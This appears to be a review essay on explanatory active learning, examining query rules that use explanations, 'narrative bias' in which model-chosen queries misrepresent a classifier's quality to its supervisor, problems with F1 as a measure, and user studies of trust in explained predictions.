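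They compared these rules with random choice and prediction entropy, using four types of network on two data sets. The first had 1,000 artificial graphs in two classes, with specially coloured nodes that gave away the label in the training set only. The second showed handwritten digits as graphs of small patches, with two patches whose colour matched the digit in training but was random in testing. The budgets were 110 corrected graphs for the first and 510 for the second. The known correct nodes stood in for an expert's answers. Averaged over the four networks, their test accuracies come to:

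| Query rule | Artificial graphs | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.9% | 28.0% |
| Most uncertain prediction | 63.0% | 24.3% |
| Most uncertain explanation | 58.9% | 28.7% |
| Most certain explanation | 59.3% | 28.3% |

Both explanation rules average within about a point of random choice on both data sets, which doesn't support Younesian and colleagues' claim that the last rule is the most consistently strong. On the digits, both rules beat prediction entropy for all four networks, but on the artificial graphs prediction entropy has the best average. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 27 points on the artificial graphs.

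Adding corrections had a clearer effect than the method of choosing them. On the digits, average accuracy was 20% without corrections and 30% when every training graph had one. With 510 randomly chosen corrections, accuracy was already close to 30%, so a better selection rule could have added little.

### Explanations written by language models

For text, the explanation can be a sentence instead of a heat map. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *XAL*, trained a model to predict a label and write a reason for it. ChatGPT supplied the training material: a reasonable explanation for each correct label, and unreasonable ones written to justify wrong labels. The model learned to give the reasonable explanations higher scores. The score of an explanation $e$ for a text $x$ is its average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word):

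$$s(e) = \frac{1}{|e|}\sum_t \log P(e_t \mid x, e_{<t})$$

The query rule combines prediction entropy with this score, favours texts for which the model's best explanation is improbable, and requires no explanations from experts.

Luo and colleagues compared the method with nine others on six tasks, with 500 labels each. It reached a macro F1 of 74.0% on sentiment in reviews, against 71.8% for the runner-up, and led by 1.8 points on replies in online debates. They also tested how much of the gain came from how examples were selected. Training on explanations but selecting examples by entropy alone beat plain entropy sampling on most tasks, and adding the explanation score to the selection rule improved results further. Selecting by the explanation score alone was much worse on most tasks.

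More recent work often uses language models to supply explanations or labels but still selects queries by uncertainty. In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether photographs of roads, building sites and warehouses complied with safety rules. The model returned a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation. People labelled only the cases where its confidence was low or it gave different answers to two versions of the prompt. For the rest, the system used the model's verdicts as training labels.

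On the traffic images, people supplied 1,054 labels and the model 2,946. Accuracy was 89.2%, almost the same as the 89.6% from 4,035 human labels. When people also gave written feedback on the explanations, accuracy after the first round rose from 85.6% to 90.4%. However, if the model is confidently wrong under both prompts, its mistake becomes a training label without anyone seeing it. Ng and colleagues reduce the weight of a label if the image resembles others that people labelled differently, but this helps only if people have labelled similar images.

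*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) applies a similar rule to the explanations themselves. Its models first predict readable attributes of an image, such as a face's hair colour, and then base the label on them. In one example with 95 photographs and 39 attributes each, people check the 2,340 most uncertain of the 3,705 attribute predictions and leave the other 1,365 unchecked.

Other projects replace the supervisor altogether. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) uses a mixture of language models as the labellers. For hate speech on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares active learning using human labels with having a language model label the whole pool. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) instead uses explanations from language models to teach people an active learning strategy, but the explanations were not yet good enough for this.

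### Can these scores reach high-confidence mistakes?

None of the experiments above counted how many high-confidence mistakes each query rule found, so the answer has to be inferred from how the rules work.

A score that uses expert masks can find some confident mistakes, because the mismatch between the explanation and the mask may be large even when the model is confident. But the score measures whether the model uses the right part of the image, not whether its label is right. The model's predictions may be correct for many of the confident cases it selects, as when a classifier recognises a disease from a hospital's marker on the film. Labelling these images may still help to remove a shortcut. A model can also base its prediction on the tumour itself and confidently name the wrong type, in which case the entropy and the mismatch are both low and the score doesn't select the image.

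Scores computed only from the model are less promising, because whatever makes the prediction wrong may also make the explanation look good. If the classifier of head scan reports has never learned what "hyperdense basilar artery" means, it may still produce a fluent reason for the label "routine". Querying the examples with the most certain explanations is meant to exploit this overconfidence, but a model may also concentrate on a few features because it has found the true cause. Luo and colleagues found that some of the texts their method selected were misclassified, which is encouraging. But uncertainty sampling also selects misclassified texts, and they don't report how confident the model was about the ones their method found.

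Information from outside the model can take much less work to collect than masks. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues use records of where each image came from, such as the hospital or the camera. Their system averages the model's uncertainty over all the images from each source, then queries mainly from the most uncertain source. An image that the model confidently misclassifies can then become a candidate for labeling because the model is uncertain about other images from the same source. On tissue images from five hospitals, this method needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy at the worst-performing hospital, while entropy sampling needed 370. The advantage shrank in other tests when each source contained a mixture of typical and unusual images, so the method depends on the records being related to where the model fails.

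## When do explained queries give a false picture of the model?

If the query rule never selects the model's high-confidence mistakes, the supervisor never sees them. Whether this makes the model look too good depends on what the supervisor sees instead. Over many rounds, the queries, predictions and explanations form a story about the model that may not match its true quality, a distortion that Popordanoska and colleagues call narrative bias.

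### Red clusters in a blue field

Their example is an artificial data set of 1,041 points on a plane, where the classifier has to predict a point's colour from its position. The 100 red points form 25 small clusters of about four points each, arranged in a five-by-five grid. The 941 blue points are spread evenly over the rest of the plane.

The classifier is a support vector machine that labels a point mainly by its similarity to nearby labelled points. After about ten labels, it correctly classifies the few red clusters that contain a labelled example and predicts blue for the others. Uncertainty sampling then picks points at the edges of those few clusters, where the prediction changes from red to blue. The new labels sharpen those edges but carry no information about the other clusters, so the next queries come from the same places. After 140 queries, the system has still found only a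 few clusters.

Suppose that by then the classifier has found five clusters of red points and labels everything else blue. It handles the edges of those clusters well, and the supervisor sees correct predictions with sensible explanations. But it misses about 80 of the 100 red points, a recall of 20%, although its accuracy is still 92% because red points are rare. Someone who has only watched it separate red from blue around those five clusters may well conclude that it can do so everywhere.

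### The four premises

The argument needs four things to be true at once:

1. The model makes enough high-confidence mistakes to matter.
2. The system picks queries by the model's own uncertainty.
3. The supervisor judges the whole model by how it does on the queries.
4. The supervisor has no independent evidence that would correct this impression.

If a model makes no high-confidence mistakes, all its errors are on low-confidence inputs, which are the ones uncertainty sampling selects. The supervisor therefore sees more errors than is typical for the model, so the model seems worse than it is.

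If the system picked queries at random, they would include the missed regions in proportion to their size. The supervisor could still get an unlucky sample, but the choice of queries would no longer bias their impression of the model. Popordanoska and colleagues point out that adding a global explanation while the model still chose the queries would not remove this bias, because the queries would still be unrepresentative.

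Popordanoska and colleagues assume the third premise, which is about people, without testing it. A supervisor who thinks of the queries as chosen for their training value could watch 50 correct predictions without concluding anything about other cases. The queries would still be unrepresentative, but they would not mislead the supervisor.

A supervisor who also knows the model's error rate on a random set of labelled cases can compare it with the impression of the model that the queries give. Popordanoska and colleagues object that a held-out set would not convey the same information as a global explanation. That is true, since an error rate doesn't show where the errors are, but the rate would be enough to show that the model fails on some cases.

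The held-out set has to be representative. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, describe classifiers that find web pages unsuitable for advertising, such as hate speech. These pages are so rare that developers sometimes keep only pages containing certain phrases, which raises the share of unsuitable ones. The filter favours particular kinds of unsuitable page and biases both the training and test data, so testing on such data could confirm a false impression of the model.

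### Defining narrative bias

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, turn the idea into a formula. Let $x_t$ be the query in round $t$, $L_t(x_t)$ the loss of that round's classifier on it, and $R_T$ the true error of the final classifier after $T$ rounds. Then

$$\text{narrative bias} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(x_t) \;-\; R_T$$

If every mistake has a loss of 1, the first term is the share of queries that the model got wrong. Queries oversell the model when they make it look better than it is, and undersell it when they make it look worse. Overselling gives a negative number under this definition.

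Suppose a model will face 1,000 cases. Of these, 900 lie in a region it has learned, where it gets 2% wrong. The other 100 lie in a region missing from its training data, where it gets 90% wrong. It makes $18 + 90 = 108$ mistakes, so its true error is 10.8%. The supervisor sees 50 queries, all from the region it has learned. For now, we treat the model as fixed, and the table shows two possible outcomes.

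| | Queries near the boundary, but mostly easy | Queries near the boundary, and hard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 2 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Error on the queries | 4% | 30% |
| True error | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Narrative bias as defined | −6.8 points | +19.2 points |
| Accuracy on the queries minus true accuracy | +6.8 points | −19.2 points |
| The model looks | better than it is | worse than it is |

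The tipping point lies between five and six wrong predictions. With 50 random queries, the supervisor would see 5.4 wrong predictions on average.

The table includes a row for accuracy because the experiments in the same paper reverse the sign used in its definition. They subtract the F1 score on the test set from the F1 score on the queries. A higher F1 is better, so overselling gives a positive number, as it does with accuracy.

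The answer can also change when some mistakes carry a higher loss than others. Suppose a mistake in the missing region has a loss of 10 and any other mistake has a loss of 1. The expected loss per case is then $(18 + 900)/1000 = 0.918$. Even with 15 wrong predictions, the average loss on the queries is 0.30, so the queries now make the model look better than it is. Popordanoska and colleagues accordingly consider the problem most serious when the high-confidence mistakes carry a high loss.

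### Old mistakes and the final model

The definition has a flaw, which is that it compares the losses of all the classifiers along the way with the error of the last one. Early classifiers are usually worse. Suppose that the model above started with a true error of 30% and improved to 10.8% halfway through:

| Queries | Wrong predictions | Error on the queries | True error at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
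| 1 to 25 | 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 26 to 50 | 1 | 4% | 10.8% |
| All 50 | 11 | 22% | 20.4% on average |

The formula gives $22 - 10.8 = +11.2$ points, which means underselling. But a supervisor who goes by the last 25 queries sees an error of 4% and thinks the model better than it is. To separate the two effects, write $R_t$ for the true error in round $t$ and split the formula in two:

$$\text{narrative bias} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[L_t(x_t) - R_t\bigr] \;+\; \Bigl[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t - R_T\Bigr]$$

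The first part comes from which queries the system chose and is $22 - 20.4 = +1.6$ points. The second part comes from the model's improvement and is $20.4 - 10.8 = +9.6$ points. With random queries, the first part would be zero on average but the second would remain, so the bias as defined can be nonzero even when the choice of queries caused none of it.

The experiments avoid this by comparing the queries and the test set in the same round. The right comparison depends on how people weigh old mistakes against recent ones. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is partly subjective and that others are possible.

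### Why the model can also look worse than it is

The four premises explain why the supervisor doesn't see the missed region, but overselling also requires the model to do well on the queries the supervisor does see. Uncertainty sampling makes this less likely because it picks the cases the model is most likely to get wrong.

Overselling therefore depends on whether the errors in the missed region outweigh the extra difficulty of the queries. In the 1,000-case example, if the missed region contains a share $u$ of all cases, the true error is $0.02 + 0.88u$. If the model gets 30% of the queries wrong, it looks too good only when $u$ is above about 0.32, almost a third of all cases. A smaller region would be enough only if its mistakes were especially serious.

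*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example in which a learner can overlook a region forever and still look bad on its queries. The data lie on a line in four groups, and the classifier sets a single cut-off and labels everything to the right of it positive.

| Group, left to right | Share of the data | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
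| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Negative in its left half, positive in its right half |
| 4 | 45% | Positive |

The best cut-off lies between groups 1 and 2. It gets only the left half of group 3 wrong, an error of 2.5%. But the first few random labels will probably all come from the two large groups, which puts the initial cut-off somewhere in group 3. Every query after that comes from group 3. The classifier settles on a cut-off in the middle of that group and labels all of group 2 wrongly, an error of 5%. No number of additional labels corrects this, because the classifier is confident about group 2 and the system never queries it.

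Dasgupta and Hsu were concerned with the classifier's error, not a supervisor's impression of it. However, a point beside the current cut-off is about as likely to be misclassified as classified correctly. A supervisor watching the predictions for such points would see roughly half of them fail, which is ten times the true error rate.

In a finite pool, the points near the cut-off eventually run out. The queries then move to points further away, which the model gets right, and the supervisor's impression of the model improves. Something similar probably happens with the red clusters, which have clean edges with few points near them. If the classes overlap, cases near the boundary stay hard however many labels the model has, so the queries should make the model look worse than it is for longer.

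The same problem occurs in active learning without a supervisor. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows that the average loss on actively chosen examples is a biased estimate of the true expected loss, whatever the model. According to *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021), choosing difficult examples raises the estimate, while overfitting lowers it, because a model does better on examples it has trained on. Overfitting matters less in explanatory active learning, where the supervisor sees each prediction before the model trains on the correct label. It would matter again if the supervisor reviewed old queries using the latest model.

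Underselling also occurs with real text. In *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022) simulated an expert labelling 200 Amazon reviews, ten at a time, to train a classifier that recognises book reviews. The system estimated the classifier's F1 by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on some of the labelled reviews and tests on the rest. With uncertainty sampling, the estimate was lower than the true F1 and fell as the expert added labels. Yet the classifier was better than one trained on randomly chosen reviews, with a true F1 of up to 0.91 compared with 0.83.

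When the simulated expert instead used a text search to find the first ten reviews and labelled random ones after that, the estimate was too high at first. So a person choosing examples can also make the model look better than it is, even if the model chooses none of them. These estimates could mislead someone deciding whether to develop a classifier further, though they are not the same as a supervisor's impressions.

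### Where high-confidence mistakes come from

Popordanoska and colleagues name three common causes: rare classes, biased samples and data that change over time.

A rare class often consists of several separate groups, and a small labelled set may contain examples from only some of them. Attenberg and Provost trained a classifier to find science posts in newsgroups, where other posts outnumbered them by about 80 to 1. With uncertainty sampling, the classifier improved quickly and then stalled. After each round, they ranked all the posts by the classifier's estimated probability that each was not about science. While performance stalled, some groups of science posts hardly moved in this ranking, including some that the classifier confidently misclassified. The classifier improved again only after the system had used up the less certain posts.

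Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, call this the missed cluster effect. In a collection of Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents lay in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning. They also trained classifiers for 43 categories with 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling. The classifier for stories about Gabon had 100% precision but only 57% recall. Someone checking the stories it selected would find no mistakes, even though it had missed more than two in five of the stories about Gabon.

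For stories about war, the classifier's recall was 54%, compared with 77% for one trained on all the labelled stories. The second classifier had far more labels, so missed clusters may not account for the whole gap. But the unlabelled stories that shared characteristic words with the labelled ones were about 15 times as likely to be relevant as stories in the pool generally, and the first classifier had rejected most of the relevant ones.

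Biased samples can cause the same problem even when no class is rare. In the example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, white dogs may be common in the world but missing from the training pictures. The same could happen with a hospital classifier if all its labelled reports came from the day shift, or from doctors who write in a similar style.

When data change over time, a model that was once accurate can become confidently wrong. The hospital might open a stroke unit whose doctors use new abbreviations, or buy a scanner that shows things the old one didn't. This cause differs from the other two because the pool may contain only old reports. No query rule can then select the new kind, and even a random sample of the pool would overstate how well the model will do in future.

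These mistakes can be systematic. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find web pages that a classifier got wrong, with higher rewards for more confident mistakes. The pages people found seemed to form coherent areas that the classifier had missed completely. Attenberg et al. add that many other common query rules tend to pass over such areas, as uncertainty sampling does.

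### Why sampling by density need not help

One obvious remedy is density-weighted sampling, which favours examples that the model is uncertain about and that resemble the rest of the pool. This avoids labelling outliers, but it finds a missed region only if that region is well represented in the unlabelled data.

Blue points fill the space around the red clusters, so without the colours the plane has no dense lumps. When Popordanoska and colleagues tried density-weighted sampling on this data set, it too picked points around the known clusters. The score also still includes uncertainty, so if a method multiplies uncertainty by density, an example on which the model is fully confident scores zero however typical it is.

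Very rare classes cause a different problem. Some methods start active learning by looking for clusters of distinct content in the pool. Attenberg and Provost expect these methods to fail under extreme imbalance, because the common class is so varied that the system could use up its labels on that class and never reach the rare one.

Clusters can help when they line up with the labels. Dasgupta and Hsu's method arranges the pool into a tree of clusters, labels random examples from each, and splits the clusters whose labels are mixed. It moves on from a cluster only when these labels suggest that nearly all of it belongs to one class, regardless of the model's confidence. In their example with four groups on a line, the method would reach group 2, which uncertainty sampling never examines.

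### Accurate explanations of the wrong cases

Narrative bias can arise even when every explanation is accurate. Suppose the hospital classifier labels 50 reports correctly, and each explanation accurately highlights "haemorrhage", meaning that deleting the word would change the prediction. The supervisor has learned something true about how the classifier handles those reports and others like them, but nothing about how it handles "hyperdense basilar artery".

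Teso and colleagues distinguish this from the problem of unfaithful explanations, which misdescribe what the model computes even for the case shown. They warn that individually faithful explanations can still give a "deceptively optimistic" picture if they don't cover the whole range of the model's behaviour. A more faithful explanation method would not solve this, because the supervisor would still see the same cases. The supervisor needs to see a representative set of cases, although that would not make unfaithful explanations accurate.

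The formula for narrative bias contains only losses on labels, not explanations, so a system that showed its predictions without reasons could have the same bias. Plain active learning avoids this bias only because the supervisor sees no predictions. With explanations, the supervisor may also wrongly conclude that the model uses good reasons everywhere.

Popordanoska and colleagues note that one could define narrative bias for explanations in the same way. If the model relied on the right words in 48 of 50 queries (96%) but in only 80% of all reports, the queries would overstate how often its reasoning is right by 16 percentage points. Measuring this requires knowing the correct reasons for each case, which most data sets don't include, so their experiments cover only the labels.

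## How large was the distortion in simulated tests?

Popordanoska and colleagues tested for narrative bias in both of their 2020 papers, using a program as the supervisor. On the artificial data with the red clusters, the queries made the model look much better than it was. On most real data sets, they made it look worse than it was, unless the researchers had planted mistakes for the model to miss. The size of these effects is less clear because the measure has problems.

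### The red clusters

The first paper used only the artificial data set, with its 941 blue and 100 red points. The classifier was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which rates the similarity of two points as

$$k(x, x') = \exp\bigl(-\gamma\,\lVert x - x' \rVert^2\bigr)$$

Popordanoska and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 100, which makes similarity fall quickly with distance. If the plane were one unit wide, neighbouring clusters would be about 0.2 apart, and the similarity between their centres would be $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02. Labelling one cluster therefore has almost no effect on the classifier's predictions for the next, though a person who saw a few clusters would probably notice the grid.

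The researchers divided the data into ten parts, each with the same share of red points. They ran the experiment ten times, holding out a different part for testing each time. Training began with five labelled points, including at least two of each colour. In every round the system picked one more point, received its true label and retrained.

The F1 score on the test points stayed low with uncertainty sampling and rose slowly with random choice, because both methods rarely picked a red point. Each test part held only about ten red points, so one of them could change recall by about ten percentage points. Averaging over the ten runs reduces this noise.

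The first paper's evidence for narrative bias is a set of plots showing the queries bunched around the known clusters. Popordanoska and colleagues conclude that the supervisor "would be wrongly persuaded to trust" the model, but they report no number for how well the model performed on its queries.

The second paper does give figures, calculated as the F1 score on the queries minus the F1 score on the test set, so a positive value means overselling. Popordanoska and colleagues tried two active learning strategies. On the artificial data, the difference was +0.34 for uncertainty sampling and +0.30 for the density-weighted version.

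A bias of +0.34 is large. A model that has found only five of the 25 clusters has an F1 of 0.33 (precision 1, recall 0.2). With that bias, it would score 0.67 on the queries, twice its true F1.

### Fifteen real data sets

The researchers then tested both strategies on 15 public data sets. Each strategy's bias was negative on 12 of the 15, which means that the queries usually made the model look worse than it was. If positive and negative bias were equally likely, 12 or more of 15 data sets would come out negative only about 2% of the time. The two strategies' results aren't independent, though, because both strategies rely on the model's uncertainty and ran on the same data.

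The artificial data set was designed to have many missed regions. In most of the real data sets, the missed regions were apparently too few or not serious enough to outweigh the difficulty of the queries.

To see what would happen if they did, Popordanoska and colleagues made a second version of every data set. They grouped the examples into 100 clusters, flipped the labels in ten of them, and gave those examples a weight of 25. The bias turned positive on these versions.

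The weight matters a great deal here. If the clusters are of equal size, the ten flipped ones contain 10% of the examples but $250/340$, or 74%, of the total weight. Suppose a model gets everything in them wrong and 5% of the other examples wrong. Suppose also that its queries all come from the other clusters, and that it gets 30% of them wrong because they are hard. (The error rates are invented, and I use error instead of F1 to keep the sums simple.)

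| | Every example counts once | Flipped examples count 25 times |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the queries | 30% | 30% |
| True error | 14.5% | 75% |
| The model looks | worse than it is | better than it is |

The model and its queries are the same in both columns. Only the weight changes, and it reverses the answer.

The result on the modified data therefore shows only that queries make a model look better than it is when the model makes many high-confidence mistakes and those mistakes are very harmful. It doesn't show how often real data sets meet those conditions. The unmodified versions are better evidence on that, and most of them point in the opposite direction.

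### Values that F1 cannot reach

Some of the reported bias values are close to 10. F1 scores lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between two of them cannot exceed 1. The paper does not explain these values.

Weighting the examples is not enough to produce them. In terms of true positives, false positives and false negatives, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Counting some examples 25 times changes both the numerator and the denominator, but the fraction still cannot exceed 1. An average loss could exceed 1, since a single mistake could have a loss of 25. The values might therefore be differences in weighted loss, or they might be sums over several rounds or percentage points.

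The last possibility would matter most. If all the values were in percentage points, the +0.34 on the artificial data would be a third of one point, which is almost no distortion. That seems unlikely for a model that missed most of the red clusters while its queries stayed close to the ones it had already learned. Still, the signs of the values are safer to rely on than their sizes, because a change of units would not affect the signs.

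### Why random queries looked biased too

Popordanoska and colleagues also found some bias in random queries on the artificial data. This is odd, because the error on random queries equals the true error on average. However, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* that such estimates usually vary a lot from sample to sample.

F1 is not an average over cases, so this guarantee does not apply to it. The problem is easiest to see when each score covers a single query. Take the model that has found five red clusters, and query one point at random from the 1,041. Usually the point is blue and the model calls it blue. There are then no true positives, false positives or false negatives for red, and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Software has to fill in some value, and the choice decides the result:

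| Measure | True score | Average over single random queries | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| F1 for red, 0/0 counted as 0 | 0.33 | 0.02 | −0.31 |
| F1 for red, 0/0 counted as 1 | 0.33 | 0.92 | +0.59 |
| Macro F1, over the classes that occur | 0.65 | 0.92 | +0.28 |

Nobody chose the queries in this example, so the true bias is zero in every row, but the last row shows an apparent bias almost as large as those reported for active learning.

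Scoring queries in batches reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The same model has an average F1 of 0.30 on batches of random queries that contain five red points, against a true F1 of 0.33. The same problem occurs when researchers average F1 over cross-validation folds. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) found that this lowered the result significantly, in line with earlier experiments by Forman and Scholz. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) lists poor averaging across runs among the practical flaws of F1.

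F1 also depends on how common each class is. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) defines a class's F1 as twice the number of correct predictions of that class, divided by the number of times the model predicts the class plus the number of times it occurs. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of red points and wrongly calls 5% of blue points red. Its F1 for red is 0.70 on the full data set, where about one point in ten is red. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would be 0.86 on queries that are half red and 0.58 on queries that are 5% red. A query rule can therefore raise or lower the model's F1 just by changing the mix of colours.

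There are ways around this, but each has a drawback. Micro F1 pools the counts for all classes and equals accuracy when every case has exactly one label (*Model validation in machine learning*, 2026). Random queries would then show no bias on average, but the missed clusters barely affect accuracy. Macro F1 gives the rare class more weight, but Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the name is used for two formulas, whose results can differ by as much as 0.5. Anyone repeating a measurement needs to know which one the researchers used.

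Reporting the difference in score between the queries and random batches of the same size, scored the same way, would help more than a new formula. Any distortion from small batches or the 0/0 rule would then affect both scores, though a difference in the mix of classes would remain. Popordanoska and colleagues plot and discuss the results for random queries without giving numbers, so that distortion can't be subtracted from the +0.34. I suspect some real overselling would remain on the artificial data, since the plots show queries that miss most of the red clusters, but I don't know how much smaller or larger than 0.34 it would be.

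The same doubt applies to the negative values on real data. Small batches can lower F1, which looks like underselling. The evidence for underselling is stronger only because other researchers have found it using measures without this flaw.

### Measurements on other models

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* measured the average loss of a fixed model, which avoids both F1 and the problem of counting an earlier model's mistakes against a later one. The researchers trained a neural network with about 80,000 weights to classify pictures, then let a query rule pick examples and compared the average loss on them with the true loss. The paper reports that the chosen examples made the loss look too high because they were the hardest ones. The effect was clear on handwritten digits that the researchers had made unbalanced and noisy, but small on ordinary pictures of clothes.

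Bossér, Sörstadius and Chehreghani (2020), in *Model-Centric and Data-Centric Aspects of Active Learning for Neural Network Models*, incidentally found a similar pattern. They selected pictures in batches of 120, choosing those for which the network gave its top two labels nearly equal probabilities. Even after training on the chosen pictures, the network was sometimes less accurate on them than on the test set.

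In another of their tests, old queries would make the model look better than it was. They trained a larger network on small colour photographs for 50 passes over the data. With few labels, it fitted its training pictures almost perfectly, and its accuracy on them fell as more labels were added. A supervisor who reviewed the early queries with the retrained model would have seen hardly any mistakes, whatever the query rule.

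In *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019) ran a simulation in which the bias changed sign as the labelled examples became easier. They used two overlapping groups of points on a line and took 30 labels from narrow bands on either side of the best cut-off. They then estimated accuracy by cross-validation on those labels, and repeated this 50 times. With the bands close to the cut-off, the estimate was much too low. With the bands far away, where the groups hardly overlap, it tended to be too high. They placed the bands by hand instead of using a query rule, so the simulation isolates the effect of difficulty but doesn't show how far off, or in which direction, a real system's estimate would be.

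Together, these studies suggest that underselling is the more likely result on ordinary data. They provide less evidence about high-confidence mistakes, because none of them tested whether the queries would reach a missed region deliberately built into the data.

### What nobody has tested

The 2020 experiments measured the difference between two scores. Because no person took part, they did not measure how far a supervisor's opinion was from the model's actual quality. A real supervisor might remember one alarming mistake better than 20 correct answers.

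The experiments on model-chosen queries did not show anyone a local explanation either, so the reported values could not reflect how explanations affect a supervisor's judgment. Plausible explanations might make a supervisor more confident in the model than its predictions alone would, or bad ones might reveal its flaws.

The later user studies in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, which Teso also worked on, involved 713 people, but they used a fictitious classifier whose errors the researchers had arranged in advance. Because no model was learning or choosing queries, the studies could test how the order of errors affects people but not how far a query rule misrepresents a model.

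No one appears to have published a replication of the 2020 bias measurements, on the same data or with other classifiers. Nor does anyone seem to have measured narrative bias in a large modern network, such as a language model that selects examples for a person to label. The networks in the studies above are tiny by current standards.

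## What do people conclude from the explanations they see?

The argument for narrative bias depends on supervisors judging the whole model by its queries. Studies with human participants show that explanations can change how much people trust a model, often in the right direction. None of them tests whether the selection of cases people see misleads them about the model.

### Good reasons, bad reasons and no reasons

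Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates in an introductory deep learning course. The students watched a machine learn to classify black-and-white pictures of three by three pixels. They knew the correct rule, that a picture is positive if both top corners are white. Each student saw three sessions of five rounds, and each round showed a picture, the machine's prediction and the correct label. The predictions were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

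The pictures, predictions and labels were identical in all three sessions, and only the explanations differed. The first session had none. In the second, the explanations highlighted the two pixels that supposedly most influenced the machine's predictions, and from the fourth round onwards these were the two top corners. In the third, the explanations never consistently highlighted the corners. After each session the students answered three questions, and the table shows how many said yes to each.

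| Question | No explanations | Explanations that reached the rule | Explanations that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on ten random pictures? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

Good explanations raised the number of students who believed that the machine had learned the rule from 6 to 11. With so few students, this increase could be chance. Even if nobody changed their mind in the other direction, a sign test gives p = 0.06. The difference between good and bad explanations, 11 students against 2, is much harder to explain by chance. But each student saw all three sessions and may have answered partly by comparing them.

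The last question matters most for narrative bias, because a check on random pictures would expose it. After good explanations, 12 students wanted the check, compared with 14 when there were no explanations, a difference too small to mean much. After bad explanations, only 7 wanted it, probably because the others had already decided that the machine was wrong.

### Teaching a real active learner

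*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) came closest to explanatory active learning as a supervisor would experience it. The model selected queries by uncertainty sampling and retrained after every label. The 36 participants, recruited from the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, read profiles from census data and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year.

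Twelve participants saw only the profile, as in plain active learning. Another twelve also saw the model's prediction, and the remaining twelve saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that influenced it most. Everyone answered 20 queries from an early model, which had started with two labelled examples, and 20 from a late model, which had received 200 correct labels. The order was random, and participants did not know which model was more advanced. After each set, they answered eight questions about whether they would trust the model in use.

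After the 20 queries, the early models had a test accuracy of 64 to 67% and the late ones about 80%, so a well-informed supervisor should have trusted the late model more. On a five-point scale, the change in trust from the early to the late model was 0.70 points more positive with explanations than in plain active learning (p = 0.03). Showing predictions without explanations had no such effect. Ghai and colleagues call this trust calibration, meaning that trust follows the model's quality.

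The participants could hardly have learned this from the predictions alone:

| Group with explanations | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on the test set | 64% | 80% |
| Queries on which the participant agreed with the model | 63% | 60% |
| Queries that the participant labelled correctly | 63% | 55% |

The late model was much better, but participants agreed with it slightly less often because its queries were harder. Someone who counted every disagreement as a model error would have underestimated its accuracy by 20 points, which is the underselling that the simulations found. Participants still trusted the late model more, perhaps because the weights in the bar chart looked more sensible. They also rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of incorrect ones (p < 0.01), which suggests that they could partly tell good reasons from bad.

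Another possible reason they were not put off is that they blamed themselves for some of the disagreements, since participants learned after every ten queries how often their own answers matched the census. But the other two groups received the same information, and their trust did not rise in the same way.

These results show that trust moved in the right direction, but not that it ended up at the right level, because a trust scale has no correct value. The late model's F1 was only about 0.59, so it was probably much worse at recognising high earners, the rarer group, than its accuracy of 80% suggests. Participants who trusted it to find high-income customers may have trusted it too much.

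### Accepting the model's wrong answers

Ghai and colleagues found that the effect of explanations on labeling depended on how well participants knew the task, which they measured with 20 practice profiles. Compared with seeing predictions alone, seeing explanations as well improved the labels of participants who did well in practice and worsened those of participants who did badly (p = 0.03). The second group also agreed more often with wrong predictions (p = 0.05). Psychologists call this anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one sees. The anchoring did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the models.

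Anchoring could also reverse the direction of narrative bias when explanations are persuasive and the supervisor doesn't know the subject well. The formula counts the model's mistakes using the correct labels, but a supervisor counts only the mistakes they notice. In the earlier example, a model with a true error of 10.8% looked worse than it was because it got 15 of 50 hard queries wrong. A supervisor who wrongly accepts 11 of those 15 answers sees only 4 mistakes, an error of 8%, and overrates the model.

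The effects of explanations also varied with other personal differences. In plain active learning, participants with no knowledge of AI placed very high trust in a model whose predictions they had never seen, and explanations lowered that trust (p = 0.05). Explanations increased reported mental effort only among participants with some knowledge of AI (p = 0.04), who may have studied them more carefully. They reduced satisfaction among participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking (p = 0.05).

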